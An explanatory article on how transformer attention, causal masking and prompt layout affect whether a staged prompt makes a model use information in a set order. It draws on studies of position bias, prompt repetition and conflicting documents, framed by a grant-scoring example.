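# Does step-by-step prompting make a language model use information in order?

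## What "order" can mean inside a language model

A staged prompt is a single prompt that contains all the material for a task and an instruction to handle that material in a set order. People write such prompts when they worry that one piece of information will influence the model's judgement of another. In a typical example from an early OpenAI guide, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI releases prompt guide for better ChatGPT and LLM performance*, the model should first solve a problem itself and then assess a student's solution included in the same prompt.

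A foundation might use a language model to score grant applications. The prompt contains the proposal, a paragraph on the applicant's reputation (university, earlier grants, prizes), and an instruction to score the proposal from 1 to 10 on its text alone, then consider the reputation and give a final recommendation. The model returns two paragraphs, and the first mentions only the proposal's text. It could have written the same two paragraphs whether it followed the instruction or took the prizes into account from the start.

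The worry has some basis. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the same ten scientific papers thousands of times and changed only the author line. Showing the authors' identities cut the model's recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rejection rate. Papers with a low-prestige affiliation got lower quality scores in every field. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found a similar bias in other models. QwQ-32B accepted 21.4% of previously rejected papers when they carried a strong affiliation and 17.5% when they carried a weak one, so most of these reversals did not depend on the affiliation. Whether telling a model to consider the text first could remove such a bias depends partly on how the model processes a prompt.

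### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and send the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, attention lets the vector at one position take in information from the vectors at other positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. At the end of it, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

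Attention is where access gets decided. In the standard definition, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, also use, each position computes three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that position i gives to an earlier position j is

w(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / (exp(qᵢ · k₁) + … + exp(qᵢ · kᵢ)), for j ≤ i,

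and position i receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The sum stops at i. This cut-off is the causal mask: each token can read only itself and the tokens before it. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, write the mask as a table that adds minus infinity to the score of every later token, which makes its weight exactly zero. Earlier tokens never get that treatment. An exponential is always positive, so each of them keeps some weight, however tiny (rounding aside).

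*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes two phases, one for the prompt and one for the answer. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the prompt and stores every token's keys and values in a cache. It processes all positions in parallel, as *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) also notes, so it does not process page one of the proposal before page nine. Only the mask and the position codes preserve page order. In the second phase, called decode, the model writes one token at a time. It compares each new token's query with the entire cache, which covers the prompt and everything written so far, then adds the new token's own key and value to the cache.

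In the grant example, suppose the prompt has 6,000 tokens and the reputation paragraph occupies tokens 5,700 to 5,900. The model produces the first token of its answer from position 6,000, where the attention sum runs over all 6,000 positions, so the keys and values for the prizes are in the cache before the model has written anything. The words "on its text alone" are also tokens in that cache. They can change the queries, keys and values that later positions compute, and so may shrink the weight on the reputation paragraph or alter what the model does with it, but they cannot change the attention mask. A staged prompt therefore leaves all its material readable from the first answer token onward and can change only how the model uses that material.

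Position in the prompt still matters in one respect. Because of the mask, the vector for each word of the proposal can contain information about the reputation only if the reputation paragraph comes first. In either order, the model can use both passages when it produces the first answer token. Layout does measurably affect answers.

Sending information later, on the other hand, guarantees that the model did not use it earlier. Suppose the foundation sends the proposal by itself, receives a score of 7, and then sends the reputation paragraph in a second message. The prizes cannot have affected the 7, because those tokens were not yet in the sequence. In the same way, material added after the model has written step one cannot have affected that step. A prompt chain applies this by using a series of separate model calls, each of which gets only the material chosen for it and, where wanted,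 earlier outputs.

The guarantee covers what is in the text, but a model also has knowledge from training. When Howell and colleagues removed the author names from their ten papers, GPT-4o-mini could still identify who wrote six of them. The team had to alter titles and abstracts until the model no longer could. A model might identify a well-known applicant from a proposal in the same way.

Reasoning models learn in training to write a long chain of thought before the final answer, often where the user cannot see it. Thousands of tokens may therefore come before "Step 1". The model has full access to the reputation paragraph while writing each of them, and it may discuss that paragraph at length. The visible first step can draw on all of this earlier text.

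In some designs, not everything is directly readable at every layer. In sliding-window attention a layer reads only nearby tokens directly, and in sparse attention the model first selects which tokens to read, as the *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) explains. According to *Graphical einops* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B uses a window of 128 tokens in 18 of its 36 layers, and Google's Gemma 4 31B uses a window of 1,024 in 50 of its 60. The other layers have no such window. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) discusses how windowed layers can relay information from one neighbourhood to the next over a limited distance, while a sparse layer can use a passage only if it includes that passage among its candidates. These limits don't help the foundation, because they follow distance or a learned estimate of relevance and may as easily put the proposal's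 opening pages out of direct reach as the prizes.

Two other designs differ more from the standard one. Recurrent networks compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size, and Wen and colleagues proved that such networks cannot reliably look up an arbitrary earlier item, even with a chain of thought. *StreamingThinker* (2025) describes a model that writes while its input is still arriving, so its early thoughts can come before later material. In an ordinary deployment, the model starts writing only after it has processed the full prompt.

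### Access, use and decision

"Did the model take the text first?" can be a question about access, use or decision. Each of these questions requires different evidence, and their answers can differ.

Order of access concerns which material the model can read when it produces a given token. Anyone who knows the model's design and has an exact record of each call can determine this without an experiment. The record must show what the call contained and in what sequence, including system messages, retrieved documents and earlier turns of the conversation. The foundation's single prompt made the text and reputation available together.

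Order of use concerns which material influences each step as the model writes it. The record of the call cannot show this. Neither can the written step, because it may discuss methods and budget even when the prizes raised the score. A test has to change the reputation, hold everything else fixed and check whether the step-one score changes. The audit by Howell and colleagues provides a usable design. They crossed 40 names with four universities and ten fields, ran every combination 50 times per prompt, and added a condition with no author details. They needed the repetitions because a model's answers can vary from run to run. They needed the condition without author details because swapping one name for another shows only the difference between the two, and both might raise the score.

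If the foundation's step-one scores rise when a famous laboratory replaces an unknown college, the institution's reputation affected step one, whatever the instruction was. Unchanged scores are harder to interpret, because the effect may be too small to detect with that number of runs, or it may appear in the tone of the comments rather than the scores.

Order of decision concerns when the final answer is settled relative to the written steps. The model's recommendation to fund might be settled only in the last paragraph, or it might be fixed before the first word of step one, in which case the steps argue for a conclusion already reached. To tell which happened, an investigator has to test the model partway through the steps, either by forcing an immediate recommendation or by trying to predict the final one from the model's internal activations at that point. If the early answer reliably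 matches the final one, the decision came early.

These orders can differ, and the differences matter to the foundation. When one prompt gives the model access to everything, the model may still give the prizes no weight in step one, and so use the information in the order the instruction intended. Or it may score the text fairly even though the prizes settled its recommendation from the outset. Splitting the work into two calls ensures that the reputation paragraph can't affect the first score. The second call may still do nothing useful, since the model might turn a 7 into "fund" for every applicant.

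### Where one step can follow another

Any staged prompt requires the model to compute one thing and then use the result to compute another. A transformer can do this both from one layer to the next within a forward pass and from one generated token to the next.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, documented order from layer to layer. One of their 15 tasks was to give the opposite of a word with a capital letter, so that "fast" becomes "Slow". They gave four models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, five solved examples at a time and blocked attention to those examples from a chosen layer onward. When the block began at a middle layer, the models often produced the half-finished answer "slow". When it began later, they produced "Slow". The researchers also decoded the hidden vectors of an unblocked run into words, and found that the intermediate answer was strongest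 in the middle layers and the final answer overtook it a few layers later. This is good evidence of order inside a single pass, but only for small two-part tasks that the models inferred from examples. It does not show that a written instruction about stages can control which layers carry out each stage.

The stack also has a fixed number of layers. A vector in one layer reads only vectors from the layer below, so information can make at most as many hops as there are layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats the computation as a circuit, which a longer prompt makes wider but no deeper in layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) bounds the longest sequence of elementary operations in one pass of Google's Gemma 3 27B. For a text of T tokens, the upper bound is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, so doubling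 the prompt raises it by only 20. To go substantially deeper, the model has to write tokens. Each written token enters at the bottom of the stack and passes through all the layers again. In a standard transformer, this is the only way a result from the late layers can get back to the early ones.

Suppose a ball is under cup 1 of five, and the instructions are to swap cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 5 and 2. Someone who writes down the ball's position after each swap writes 3, 5, 2, and at each step needs only the last position and the next instruction. Each swap is a permutation of the five cups, so the task is to compose a list of permutations. A machine that works in parallel can combine neighbouring permutations into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, which takes about log₂ n rounds for n permutations instead of n. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the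 list, while the model's number of layers is fixed.

Li, Liu and colleagues proved a formal version of this intuition by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision that answers at once can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, which do not include composing permutations of five objects. But if the model can write T intermediate tokens before answering, then for any circuit with T gates, some fixed-depth transformer computes the same thing, with vectors that need to grow only with the logarithm of the input length. The proof assigns one written token to each gate. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from the text so far, the feed-forward network computes the output, and the model writes that output where the next step can read it.

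The experiments agreed with the theory. Small transformers that had to compose permutations without written steps mostly scored around 20%, the same as guessing a number from one to five. With the partial results written out, even shallow transformers learned the task.

The theorem has limits. If numerical precision can grow with the input, the claim that a model cannot handle permutations in one pass depends on a widely accepted conjecture from complexity theory. In this setting, written steps add nothing if their number grows only logarithmically with the input. The positive half of the theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

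He and colleagues tested small trained transformers on a task much like the cup game. Without written steps, the models could follow the running result for about 8 items with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. That is far more items than layers, presumably because the models found something like the merging shortcut. Models trained to write only every second or every fourth partial result, or even fewer, stayed at chance. The team then gave the open-weight model Qwen3-32B the problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object. With four rotations, it was right 62% of the time with its chain of thought and at most 3% without.

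How many steps a large model can complete in a single pass varies considerably with the task. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked models to pick the branch of a graph that leads to a given endpoint, which requires tracing the path back step by step. Without writing the steps out, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five, and GPT-5.4 (OpenAI, March 2026) managed seven with its reasoning switched off. Models trained to write the path out solved cases with twenty steps, the most tested. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested smaller models, of up to 8 billion parameters, on a two-step question about birth years posed in seven short sentences. Few beat chance when they didn't write out the middle step, though larger models may well do better. These step counts will probably keep rising, but a fixed stack of layers will still limit what a model can do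 on long serial problems in a single pass.

Scoring a grant proposal is unlikely to be a problem of that kind. The model doesn't have to finish judging the text before it considers the prizes, because a single pass can use both and produce a blended score as the first token of step one. Writing out a first step lets the model record a text-only judgement and read it back later. The depth argument would be stronger if the second step relied on a long calculation, such as a budget in which each year's figure depends on the year before.

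## Choosing what comes first in the prompt

If the foundation places the reputation paragraph after the proposal, the causal mask keeps the applicant's reputation out of the proposal's vectors, which an instruction can't guarantee.

The same rule applies to questions, instructions and scoring scales. A question at the top of the prompt can shape how the model encodes the documents below it, but the question's vectors contain nothing about those documents. Ok and Lee (2026) found in *Lost in the Prompt Order* that putting the question first can substantially hurt performance.

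### Passage first or question first

Ok and Lee gave models reading-comprehension questions with four answer options each, placing the passage either before the question and options or after them. The questions came from four datasets: LogiQA (logic questions from the Chinese civil service exam), SciQ (school science), and RACE-M and RACE-H (English exams from Chinese middle and high schools). The 21 models belonged to the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 families, had 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and all used a causal mask. The models wrote no reasoning. Ok and Lee took whichever of the letters A to D a model rated most probable as the next token as its answer.

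Average accuracy was 69.26% with the passage first and 54.54% with the passage last. Guessing would give 25%. All 21 models did better on average with the passage first, by between 10.0 and 18.6 points.

Models may do better with the passage first because they see more prompts in that order during training. If so, instruction tuning, a training stage with many such prompts, should widen the accuracy gap between the two orders, and a few solved examples with the passage last should narrow it. Ok and Lee compared nine pairs of models before and after instruction tuning and found nearly the same gap, 14.70 and 14.12 points. Five solved examples raised passage-last accuracy by only 3.1 points on average, but five of the models gained between 7 and 11 points, so unfamiliarity probably contributes in some cases.

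The gap can't be due to the models losing the options while processing the passage. When Ok and Lee asked the models to repeat the options word for word, the models did so 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with the passage first.

The remaining explanation was the causal mask. When the options come first, the model computes its vectors for an option such as "the river flooded" before it has processed the passage. It then has to compare all four options with the passage at the final position, where it produces the answer letter. When the passage comes first, the vectors for each option can reflect how well that option fits the passage.

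If this is right, models without such a mask should show little or no gap. Ok and Lee tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, older encoder models in which every token can attend to the whole input. Their average gap was almost exactly zero, but they scored between 21% and 24%, no better than guessing, so they could hardly have shown a gap whatever the cause. Flan-T5 is a better comparison because it processes the prompt with an encoder and can do the task. Its four versions averaged between 49% and 77%, with a mean gap of 2.3 points. Dream is a 7-billion-parameter model that generates text by refining a noisy draft and lets tokens attend in both directions within a block. Its two versions scored about 78% to 80%, with gaps of −0.4 and 1.5 points. Both Flan-T5 and Dream were trained on ordinary text, so they should also have had a large gap if familiarity were the main cause.

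FalconMamba-7B, which processes text strictly from left to right without attention, had a gap of more than 18 points. The gap therefore seems to come from one-directional processing in general, whether or not a model uses attention.

### A bottleneck at the last position

Ok and Lee also intervened inside the 21 models. The averages were:

| Layout | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | 69.26% |
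| Same layout, but option tokens cannot read the passage | 42.46% |
| Question, options, passage | 54.54% |
| Same layout, with option vectors from a passage-first run | 60.49% |
| Question, options, passage, options again | 62.76% |

Blocking only the options' attention to the passage (second row) lowered accuracy by 26.8 points, to well below its level in the passage-last layout that the block was meant to imitate. The Llama and Gemma models lost about 12 points on average, close to the 14 or so they lose from the layout itself. The Qwen models lost about 40, and several dropped to chance even on SciQ, where they otherwise do well with the passage last. The block probably did some additional damage to the Qwen models, because nothing in training resembled it. The Llama and Gemma results are therefore more convincing evidence that the options' access to the passage matters.

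The fourth row is an example of activation patching, which replaces internal activations from one run with those from another. Ok and Lee ran each question in both layouts and copied the option vectors from the passage-first run into the middle and later layers of the passage-last run. This added 6.0 points on average, but Qwen3-4B gained 16.6 points while the six Llama models lost about 1 point on average. Perhaps the copied vectors, which come from different positions in a different prompt, do not fit every model equally well.

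Repeating the options after the passage was simpler and worked better. It added 8.2 points, more than half the gap, and raised every model's average. Because the second copy comes after the passage, the model can compute new vectors for the options that take the passage into account.

Ok and Lee write that the context "becomes invisible to options" when it comes last. This is literally true of the option tokens, but the last position in the prompt can attend to the passage whether the passage comes first or last, as they acknowledge in their formal analysis. How much this helps depends on the model and the task. On the four multiple-choice datasets, the 21 models did about as well with the passage last as with no passage. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, clearly benefited from a passage that came last, though less than from one that came first. It scored 66.4% without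 the passage, 75.5% with the passage last and 87.4% with the passage first.

A test with free-form answers gives stronger evidence. Ok and Lee gave ten of the models questions from SQuAD 2.0, where the answer is usually a short phrase in the passage, and measured how many words the answer shared with the correct one (an F1 score, up to 100). The average was 17.3 without the passage, 49.5 with the passage after the question and 61.2 with the passage before it. Even when the passage came last, it accounted for most of the models' score. Copying a phrase may suffer less from this layout because the passage's tokens can attend to the question and help to mark the relevant words. Comparing four options requires more computation at the last position. The problem is a bottleneck whose size and remedy depend on which parts of the prompt the model must compare.

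Ok and Lee also found that the gap was 22.4 points when the correct answer was option A but only 9.9 when it was option D. They attribute this to option D being nearest to the passage. But the mask hides the passage from all four options equally, so the difference must come from something else, such as a tendency to choose the last option when the model is unsure.

If the bottleneck lies in a single position, step-by-step prompting should relieve it, because the tokens the model writes come after the whole prompt and can attend to both the options and the passage. When Ok and Lee asked the models to think step by step, the gap shrank from 14.72 to 7.47 points. Some of that narrowing could come from a change in scoring, because they had to extract a letter from free text, and accuracy fell in both layouts, to 58.1% and 50.6%. The Gemini result is better evidence because the scoring stayed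 the same. Step-by-step prompting raised passage-last accuracy from 75.5% to 90.9% and passage-first accuracy from 87.4% to 92.9%, which cut the gap from 11.8 to 2.0 points.

So in a staged prompt, writing out the first step can undo much of the harm from an awkward layout, but it does not prevent the reputation paragraph from affecting that step.

### Saying everything twice

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, sent models the whole prompt twice in a row. The model can use the entire first copy when it processes each token of the second, so the original order matters much less. In February and March 2025, they tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on seven benchmarks. They ran three of these, all multiple-choice, both with the question first and with the options first, which made 70 combinations of model and test.

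With reasoning discouraged, repetition gave a statistically significant improvement in 47 of the 70 and a significant loss in none. The threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would have produced only a handful of significant results, with losses as well as gains. The gains were larger when the options came before the question, as expected from the mask. Some gains were very large. When the task was to give the 25th name in a list of 50, with the request at the end, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21.33% to 97.33%, presumably because the model could encode each name in the second copy of the list with the request already in context. To check whether the extra length alone explained the gains, Leviathan and colleagues padded the prompt to the same length with full stops, which did not help.

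When the models were asked to think step by step, almost all the benefit of repeating the prompt disappeared. Repetition improved results in 5 of 28 tests, worsened them in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. The paper points out that written reasoning often begins by restating parts of the request, so the model already does some of the repetition itself.

Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, found no benefit from repeating only the question. They gave five models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, 500 questions from each of three reading datasets and stated each question one, three or five times. The largest gain was 6 points, for Llama 3.1 when it was given no passage, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

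The two studies are compatible. In Shaier and colleagues' main condition, the passage came before the question, so the model could use the whole passage when processing the first copy of the question, and further copies gave it access to nothing new. They also tried putting the question both before and after the passage, which lets the model use the question while processing the passage. Accuracy stayed about the same; GPT-4o-mini, for instance, scored 58% on the dataset HotPotQA with the question only at the end and 56% with it at both ends. On ordinary reading questions, telling these models in advance what to look for made little difference. The name-counting task shows that it can matter a great deal when the question determines how the model needs to process each item.

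Repeating the whole prompt would be a mistake for the foundation if it wants to keep reputation from affecting how the model reads the proposal. The second copy of the proposal comes after the first copy of the reputation paragraph, so its vectors can include information about the prizes. Repeating only the scoring criteria after the proposal avoids this and gives the model most of what it needs.

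### When documents disagree

A brilliant reputation and a weak proposal favor opposite recommendations. The causal mask lets the model use whichever comes first when it encodes the second, but not the reverse. This doesn't determine which has more influence on the answer, which only experiments can show.

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested six open-weight models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each question had one web page that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it, and the models had to answer immediately. Without either page, average accuracy was 82.4%. The correct page alone raised it to 91.6%, and the incorrect page alone lowered it to 42.5%. With both pages in the prompt, accuracy was 82.5% when the correct one came first and 71.4% when it came second.

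All six models did better with the correct page first, and swapping the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of a model's answers. The first page had more influence in these models, but the size of the effect varied widely. Microsoft's Phi-4 lost 19.4 points when the incorrect page came first, while Qwen3.5-9B lost only 2.1.

Other studies disagree on the direction of the effect. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) also found that models anchor on early documents when the evidence conflicts. But in *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models that had to follow the most recent source generally did better when it came later in the prompt. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) reports that swapping the order of a correct and a conflicting text shifted results by −11.4 to +55.6 points across six combinations. A rule such as "the first document wins" may therefore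 not hold for another model or task.

Reasoning seems to make order matter less. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found generally smaller order effects in reasoning models, with OpenAI's o3-mini the most stable. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison. They gave models a biological hypothesis and a list of ten experimental results, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. One result was strong and relevant, and the other nine were neutral padding. They moved the strong result between positions 1, 4, 7 and 10 and kept the others in the same order.

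They measured the difference in decibans, a logarithmic scale on which 10 decibans multiply the odds by ten. Without reasoning, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave an answer 0.69 decibans higher when the strong result came first than when it came later, which is like moving from 50% to 54%. With reasoning, the difference was 0.20. With high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol showed a difference of −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, also with high reasoning effort, showed a difference of −0.27, meaning its answer was slightly higher when the strong result came later, by less than two percentage points near 50%. The padding did not contradict the strong result, so the test provides little evidence about how these models settle a real conflict. It shows that position alone need not have much effect on a strong model's answer when the list of evidence is short.

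The words around a document can matter more than its place. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, two short texts that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". One text presented itself as an official guideline and the other as a recent team update. Simply swapping the texts would not have been enough, because the model may favour one of the words regardless of the source. Fitch therefore ran each pair of words in four versions, which crossed the order of the texts with the assignment of words to sources. If e is the model's preference for "Waterfall" on a log-odds scale, then

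effect of the source = (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄) / 4,

where "Waterfall" is the recent recommendation in versions 1 and 2 and the older one in versions 3 and 4. A general preference for "Waterfall" raises all four numbers equally and cancels out. A similar sum, which compares the versions where "Waterfall" comes last with those where it comes first, gives the effect of position.

In the clearest condition, the source effect was 1.054 and the position effect was 0.265, in favour of the first text. Changing the source of a recommendation shifted the odds by a factor of about 8, and changing its position shifted them by a factor of about 1.7. The first text had an advantage in all ten conditions, ranging from 0.172 to 0.884 depending on the wording. The 4-to-1 ratio of source effect to position effect won't hold generally, because Fitch used only 13 pairs of words, one small model and very short prompts,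 and both the heading and the sentence itself identified the source. Still, the foundation should pay attention to its headings, because the same paragraph could have quite different influence under "Background on the applicant" than under "Assessment by our expert panel". There is separate evidence on explicit instructions about which source to trust.

### A layout for the foundation

Developers mostly recommend putting documents first. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers its current models up to Claude Fable 5.2, advises users with more than about 20,000 tokens of material to place long documents near the top, above the question, instructions and examples. It also suggests labelling each document with its source and asking the model to quote relevant passages before doing the task. An earlier Anthropic page, *Long context tips*, reported a benefit of up to 30% in tests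 from putting the question at the end. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* also recommends placing questions and specific instructions after large amounts of data.

For GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, OpenAI got the best results by putting instructions both before and after a long context, according to *How to Master GPT-4.1 Prompts*, a third-party guide. If the instructions appeared only once, OpenAI preferred them before the context. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ok and Lee, who moved questions and answer options, not general instructions. An instruction on how to treat a document may work better before the document because the model can then use it while encoding the document. But Google's guide also covers instructions and favours putting them at the end, so the best position probably depends on the model.

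The foundation could arrange its prompt like this:

1. the proposal
2. the scoring criteria and the 1-to-10 scale
3. the reputation paragraph, under a neutral heading
4. the instruction to score the text first and then make a recommendation.

If the proposal comes first, the criteria second and the prizes last, the proposal's vectors contain nothing about reputation. The criteria's vectors can reflect how well the proposal meets them, also without influence from the prizes. If the model is more influenced by whatever comes first, this order favors the proposal's text.

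The reputation paragraph now sits close to the answer, which could increase its influence in a model that favours later material. If the proposal is long, the model may also make worse use of criteria in the middle of the prompt, which is known as the lost-in-the-middle effect. Repeating the criteria at the end would help with that, but the prizes could then influence how the model processes the second copy.

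None of this prevents the model from using the reputation paragraph when it generates the first answer token. The foundation can test whether the order matters for its own model by scoring a sample of applications twice, with items 1 and 3 swapped the second time and everything else unchanged. If the scores barely change, it can choose the more convenient layout. But stable scores would not show that step one is unaffected by reputation, because the prizes could raise the score equally in both layouts.

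## Where the evidence sits and how long the prompt is

A staged prompt can tell a model to start with the proposal, but the model still has to find the relevant passages as it writes each step. How well it does this depends partly on where those passages are and how much other text surrounds them. If step one is about the budget, which is on page 14 of 30, the model may miss it and still write a plausible paragraph about costs.

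### The lost-in-the-middle effect

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that gave this effect its name. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and paired each with a Wikipedia paragraph that answered it. They mixed that paragraph with 9, 19 or 29 other passages that a search system had ranked as relevant but did not contain the answer. The question came last. They moved the answer paragraph to different positions and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

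With 20 documents, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo gave these results:

| Position of the answer | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |

The scores form a U when plotted against the answer's position. With the answer in the 10th or 15th position, the model scored slightly below the 56.1% it got with no documents. It scored 88.3% when given only the right paragraph. Position mattered much less for Anthropic's Claude-1.3, which scored between 55.9% and 60.1%.

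The search system had sorted the other passages by relevance, so the models might have learned to favor passages near the top. Liu and colleagues shuffled the passages and stated in the prompt that the order was random, but the U-shaped accuracy curve remained. It also remained when they replaced the similar passages with random ones, although accuracy rose.

In a second experiment, the prompt listed up to 300 pairs of random identifiers instead of ordinary text, and the model had to return the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, while a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer context window fell to 45.6% when the requested pair was in its worst position. When the requested identifier appeared both before and after the list, that model scored 100%. The same change made little difference to the document questions, and Shaier and colleagues later found much the same with repeated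 questions.

### How much of the effect remains

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the document test on eight newer models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4. They used 20 documents, the same five positions, and 500 questions in each of four languages. For five of the models, the table gives the difference in points between the best and worst positions with reasoning switched off.

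| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-5.2's best and worst scores differed by 2.1 points, or about ten questions out of 500, compared with 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. Chance alone would produce some gap, so GPT-5.2 may have almost no position bias on this task in English. But the effect has not disappeared, since most of the models still did better with the answer at either end than in the middle.

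The comparison with 2023 somewhat overstates the progress, because Li and colleagues filled the prompt with random documents, which are easier to tell apart from the right one than the similar passages in the main 2023 test. The pages of a grant proposal all concern the same project, so they are more like the 2023 passages.

Position mattered even less when the two DeepSeek models reasoned before answering. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In 38.4% of these cases, the model without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 27.7% it had missed the most relevant document. They could not identify a cause for the rest.

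Li and colleagues tested ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on a different task, multiple-choice questions in which they moved the correct option between A and D. Adding "Let's think step by step" reduced the gap between positions in six of the eight models, including Qwen3-235B, where it fell from 12.1 to 2.7 points. But it stayed at 3.6 in GPT-5.2 and rose from 1.6 to 3.4 in DeepSeek-V3.2. When the prompt also included five solved examples, showing the reasoning rather than just the answers reduced the gap in seven models but raised it from 2.2 to 8.1 in GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues call the benefit of step-by-step prompting consistent, which overstates it for the strongest models. Choosing between four short options also differs from finding a passage among 20 documents, so these results are only indirect evidence about staged prompts.

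Neither study tests a very long prompt. The 20 documents in the 2023 experiment came to about 3,000 tokens, half the length of the foundation's prompt.

### When the task itself is in the middle

Models can also overlook instructions in a long prompt. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a grade-school maths problem in the middle or at the end of a prompt of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. They filled the rest of the prompt with solved maths problems, unanswered maths problems or ordinary prose. With only 50 problems per condition, differences of a few points mean little, but some of the drops were very large.

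When a 64,000-token prompt was filled with worked solutions, which resemble the task, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end and 8% of those placed in the middle. When the prompt was filled with ordinary prose, the model did about equally well in both places.

Newer models did better with the worked solutions. At 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 scored within 4 points of their end-position accuracy, though MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32 points. With unanswered problems, accuracy dropped for all four models, by 16 to 56 points depending on the model and prompt length.

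These models may have solved the wrong problem. In the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers from the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions could explain much of what looks like a position effect. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the task at the end brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal scores. At 64,000 tokens, Zhang and colleagues tried this on four of the older models, and it fully restored the scores of only two.

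The foundation would run a similar risk if it put ten proposals in one prompt, each followed by its own instruction to score the text alone. The model could apply an instruction to the wrong proposal or give a proposal the score meant for the one next to it. Sending one proposal per prompt, with the instruction at the end, avoids this.

### Two explanations for the U

One explanation is that the U comes from the structure of the transformer. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows that the shape exists before any training. In an untrained model, the queries and keys are random, so attention doesn't systematically favor any token. Attention at each position therefore roughly averages all the tokens the causal mask allows.

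In a simple example, a model with two layers reads a prompt of four tokens. In the first layer, each position averages its own token with all the earlier ones, so position 1 keeps only token 1. In the second layer, position 4 averages the four results. Token 1 went into all four of them and token 4 into only one, so token 1 contributes 52% of the final mixture, and tokens 2, 3 and 4 contribute 27%, 15% and 6%.

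So far this favours only the beginning. But a transformer also has residual connections, which add each position's old vector to what attention brings in. If each layer keeps half of the old vector and takes half from the average, the four tokens' shares become 26%, 19%, 16% and 39%. The last token then has the most influence, followed by the first, and the middle tokens have the least.

For a long prompt and H layers without residual connections, Chowdhury derives the influence of a token at position x, measured as a fraction of the prompt's length:

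ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!

With one layer, every position in the prompt has the same influence, but adding layers concentrates the influence near the start. If attention supplies a share α of each layer's output, residual connections add a spike of (1 − α)^H at the final token, where H is the number of layers.

Chowdhury tested this theory on an untrained 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, by measuring how strongly each of 2,048 input positions affected the final vector. The predicted and measured rankings had a correlation of 0.99. Removing the model's position codes, which tell attention how far apart two tokens are, made almost no difference. The trained model kept the overall U shape but also had sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents.

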